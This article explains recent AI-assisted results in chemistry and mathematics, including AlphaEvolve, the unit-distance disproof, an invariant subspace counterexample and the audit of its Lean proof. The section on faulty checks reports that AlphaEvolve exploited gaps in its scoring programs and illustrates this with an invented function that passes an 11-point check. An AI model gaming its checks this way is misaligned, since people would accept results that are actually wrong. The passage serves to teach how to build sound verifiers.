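All eight targets that formed an ordered crystal met three conditions. Each lay below the hull in the database the team used for comparison, had a predicted probability of disorder under 20%, and kept its shape when a simulation displaced its atoms slightly. Three other targets also met all three conditions but did not form an ordered crystal. The team drew these conditions from the same 34 results, so they still need to be tested on new compounds.

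Expert knowledge may also help researchers choose targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues point to an earlier search by Gautier and colleagues, who considered only compounds of three elements in equal proportions with 18 outer electrons per formula unit, a family that chemists understand well. Gautier's team tried to make 16 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides in three-element systems where no compound of all three elements was known, and none formed.

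An AI-guided search has also led to two new oxides of calcium and ruthenium. *Computer-assisted discovery and rational synthesis of ternary oxides* describes how researchers used DFT with AI feedback to search six families of oxides, which chemists considered well explored, for possible compounds. Experts then chose which candidates to pursue. The team recorded X-ray patterns while heating the ingredients, so it could watch compounds form and disappear instead of seeing only what remained after cooling.

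Only one of the six families produced new compounds, both of them oxides. The researchers determined their structure and composition by combining powder X-ray diffraction with two other methods. In one, an electron microscope scans a narrow beam across the sample and records a diffraction pattern at each point, so researchers can examine individual grains in a mixture. The other measures magnetism with a very sensitive detector. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, neither oxide was a compound that the calculations had predicted. The search had still led the chemists to a productive combination of elements, and Cubuk now says GNoME's list should guide chemists in much the same way.

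## 2025 and 2026: Mathematical results that surprised specialists, and how they were checked

Mathematicians can usually settle whether a result is right, as long as their check tests what they think it tests, whereas chemists can argue for years about what a powder contains.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues ran DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on some others. The team also reported the failures, information Davis had wanted about FunSearch.

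As with matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that searched for an answer. Each program had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and was scored on the best answer it found. On one problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model. The team thinks AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent enough time looking for.

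One problem concerns Kakeya sets. In a grid with *p* values per coordinate, where *p* is a prime, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the grid's 125 points, and a proven bound requires at least 39. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement is tiny.

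A computer can count the points for one prime but not for infinitely many, so Deep Think, another Google system, derived the formula and a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it. The proof for four dimensions used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

In another experiment, the team asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a related kind of set, in a two-dimensional grid with *q* values per coordinate. Its first sets left out only about *q* log *q* of the *q*² points. The team then told it that leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how, and it soon found such sets. Herrmann and Pallez had suspected that knowing what was possible similarly helped them improve on FunSearch's packing rule.

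### A good score from a faulty check

AlphaEvolve keeps whatever scores well, so an error in the scoring program can misdirect the whole search. The team saw it exploit gaps between tested points and unreliable answers from cheap language models.

A simple invented task shows how such gaps can mislead a search. Suppose the goal is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The right answer is a function that is zero everywhere. But suppose the checker tests only the 11 points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A search might then produce

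*f*(*x*) = −sin²(10π*x*)

This function is zero at all 11 points, so it passes. Everywhere else it is negative, which breaks the rule. It reaches −1 halfway between the points, and its average is −0.5. Its score is better than any function that follows the rule could achieve because the checker tested only those 11 points.

Testing the midpoints as well would catch this function but not −sin²(20π*x*), which is zero at those points too. A sound checker must also rule out negative values between the tested points. If the function's slope is never steeper than *L* and the tested points are *h* apart, the function can fall by at most *Lh*/2 between a tested point and the nearest midpoint. Requiring every tested value to be at least *Lh*/2 therefore guarantees that the function is never negative.

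In the invented task, an average below zero reveals the error, but a real problem may have no such sign. One of the 67 problems also requires a function that is never negative, and scores it by how strongly it can overlap with a reversed copy of itself, with lower scores being better. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992, and mathematicians had proved that no function can score below 1.28. If a faulty checker reported 1.2, anyone who knew the bound would look for a mistake, but a false score of 1.45 would look like a new record.

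### Why specialists believed Erdős's conjecture

In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which specialists had believed for decades. Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof of his bound, and later raised the prize to $500. He consistently thought the bound was true, though he wrote that it would be "very difficult to prove" if so. In the companion paper he wrote with colleagues, Noga Alon says it would be fair to claim that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem.

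The belief had three main grounds. First, nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's own construction since 1946.

Second, the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance. According to Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, people believed it partly because Alon, Bucić and Sauermann had proved in 2025 that, for a typical way of measuring distance in the plane, *n* points have at most about *n* log₂ *n* pairs at distance 1. But ordinary distance isn't typical, because it comes from sums of two squares, which have a rich structure that number theorists have studied for centuries.

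The third reason to believe the unit distance conjecture was a related Erdős conjecture about the minimum number of different distances between *n* points. It follows from the unit distance conjecture, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved it almost completely. Gowers took this as a sign that somebody would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too, but he now calls that story incorrect. Because a false statement can have true consequences, Guth and Katz's proof only weakly supported the unit distance conjecture.

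### From one grid to larger number systems

Erdős started from a square grid. A point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1. It has 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². It has 32 at distance √1105, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways. Shrinking the grid makes the most common distance equal to 1. As the grid grows, the number of neighbours at the most common distance increases, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

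The points of this grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Among them, 5 is no longer prime, since 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + *i*) / (2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*) / 5

which lies exactly 1 from zero. Each number like this gives a direction in which a point can have a neighbour at distance 1.

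Erdős obtained more directions by using more primes. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems, in which specifying each number takes 2*f* whole numbers instead of two. In a suitable system, a single prime such as 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations. Not all of these combinations yield a usable number, but allowing higher powers of the factors provides enough that do. Each number in the system also marks a point in the plane, so the result is still a set of points in the plane.

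The size of the set also grows exponentially with *f*. To take invented figures, suppose there were *n* = 1,000^*f* points, each with about 2^*f* neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point would have about *n*^0.1 neighbours, and the number of pairs would grow roughly like *n*^1.1. The real gain is much smaller. One version of the proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is still enough to refute the conjecture, because growth with any fixed exponent above 1 eventually exceeds Erdős's bound.

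The gain would disappear if the number systems became too unwieldy as *f* increased. Number theorists already knew, from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, that suitable infinite sequences of systems exist.

Sawin explains why people could easily miss this. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one larger number system and take more and more points from it. That gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, whichever system one chooses, so there is no sign that larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, thought of letting the systems grow but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

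Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the paper's authors, believes the right group of experts could have found a counterexample within a month if they had tried. Nobody had a reason to assemble them. Most of the model's published reasoning, by contrast, deals with constructing a counterexample.

### Who checked the disproof

A short calculation was enough to check the Jacobian counterexample, but the unit distance disproof involves infinitely many sets of points, so checking it meant working through the argument. OpenAI asked mathematicians who knew the relevant number theory to do this, including Daniel Litt, who soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Alon and colleagues then wrote a simpler proof of only a few pages. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if the final argument had been longer.

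Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long argued for computer-checked proofs, describes the announcement in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). No computer had yet checked the proof, but Buzzard knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for it and trusted a few of them.

Wood points out that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have offered wrong proofs. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not ready for this. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this proof was the most striking result of many attempts.

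### The invariant subspace problem

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, rules that turn one vector into another and respect addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Finding an invariant subspace lets mathematicians break an operator into simpler parts.

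Any operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or more has an invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. For example, rotating the plane by 90° turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*), which moves every real line through the origin. But it turns the complex vector (1, −*i*) into (*i*, 1), which is *i* times the original, so the complex multiples of that vector form an invariant subspace.

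The open question was about Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Its vectors can be infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. One operator on this space shifts every list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It turns no nonzero list into a multiple of itself, so the argument for finite dimensions fails, but the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator (one that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor) has a closed invariant subspace (one that contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its vectors).

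Earlier results pointed both ways, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026).

| Year | Result or claim | Answer it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Aronszajn and Smith prove that compact operators, which resemble finite ones, have invariant subspaces | Yes |
| 1973 | Lomonosov extends this to operators that commute with a compact one | Yes |
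| 1980s | Enflo and Read construct operators without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, a more general kind of space | No |
| 2013 | Cowen and Gallardo announce a proof for Hilbert space, then withdraw it after a gap comes to light | Yes |
| 2023 | Enflo announces a proof for Hilbert space, which other specialists do not confirm | Yes |

A shared expectation like the one about unit distances is hard to find here. The proofs announced for Hilbert space all concluded that an invariant subspace always exists. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a formal statement written before the question was settled, also frames the task as proving that one always exists. But the Banach-space examples gave specialists a good reason to take the opposite answer seriously. Enflo had constructed one of those examples himself, and Brownlowe (2023), in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace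 problem'?*, suggests that Enflo's new claim deserved more attention than most ambitious attempts at famous problems. Despite his reputation, the claim still had to be checked.

### How Claude built the counterexample

An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the proof on November 14. Claude built the operator as the limit of simpler operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Each simpler operator starts from a block that sends every vector to zero when applied enough times, much as shifting a list of three numbers to the right three times leaves only zeros. Claude then showed that assuming the final operator has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

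Claude had read an October result by OpenAI about a weaker question, which asked only for an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace. A hyperinvariant subspace is invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one, so an operator can have invariant subspaces without having hyperinvariant ones, as OpenAI's does. Its construction separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. If *P* is such a projection and *T* is the operator, then *T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*), so *T* never moves a vector out of the subspace onto which *P* projects. Claude instead linked copies of each block by small perturbations.

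Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the five-page argument. Anthropic also published a version for the proof checker Lean.

### What Lean checks

A Lean proof begins with definitions and the exact statement to be proved. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from what came before. This check removes the risk that a reader will miss a gap like the one in Cowen and Gallardo's argument.

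Besides passing the kernel's check, a complete Lean proof must not contain the word "sorry", which marks an unfinished step. It also shouldn't add axioms to the three that Lean's standard mathematics uses, because somebody could otherwise assume the theorem itself as an axiom and derive it in one line.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside test of Anthropic's files. The auditors rebuilt the proof on a separate installation and traced the 55,855 definitions and results on which it depends. They found only the three standard axioms and no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Three checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. The auditors also gave one checker a version with a necessary axiom missing, and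 the checker rejected it.

The Lean proof differs slightly from the written one. It obtains the operator through a weaker kind of limit, and one estimate contains an extra factor of two. Neither difference affects the theorem, but they mean that Lean has verified a slightly different proof of it, not every sentence of the paper. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step explanation of the argument.

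Since the theorem is proved, Enflo's 2023 claim is false. So is a similar one that Charles Neville made the same year.

### What people still have to judge

No program can check whether a formal statement expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask. In the unit distance problem, a natural-looking mistake would make the question trivial. Lean's mathematical library can represent a point in the plane as a pair of numbers, but the default distance between two such pairs is the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences. If half the points lie at different heights between 0 and 1 on one vertical line, and the other half do the same on a line 1 unit to the right, every point on the left is exactly 1 from every point on the right, because the horizontal difference is 1 and the vertical difference is never larger. This gives 2,500 pairs for 100 points and *n*²/4 pairs in general,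 which would refute the misstated conjecture in a few lines.

Lean would accept that proof even though it would have nothing to do with Erdős's problem, so the Lean version of the disproof specifies ordinary Euclidean distance.

The word "closed" is just as important in the invariant subspace problem. If subspaces didn't have to be closed, the answer would be an easy yes. The finite linear combinations of any nonzero vector and its images under repeated application of the operator form an invariant subspace, which is always too small to be the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself removed the requirement from Anthropic's statement, and the proof failed, as it should. The auditors also expanded the definitions to confirm that the theorem is about Hilbert space, since the same result for Banach spaces is decades old.

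A proof checker also doesn't detect earlier work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a Lean proof that Claude took about eleven days to write in August 2026, but Andrew Wiles had published a proof of the theorem in 1995. The unit-distance result was new but used many existing ideas. Wood found that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. She would assume that a human author who left it out did not know of it, but a model trained on the literature has in some sense seen it.

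Mathematicians also disagree about how much a correct and new result matters. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance paper to one of the field's leading journals "without any hesitation". Bloom thinks specialists learned from it that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected. But Bloom also expects some to be disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which refutes another well-known conjecture, appeared the same month and already cites the companion paper by Alon and colleagues.
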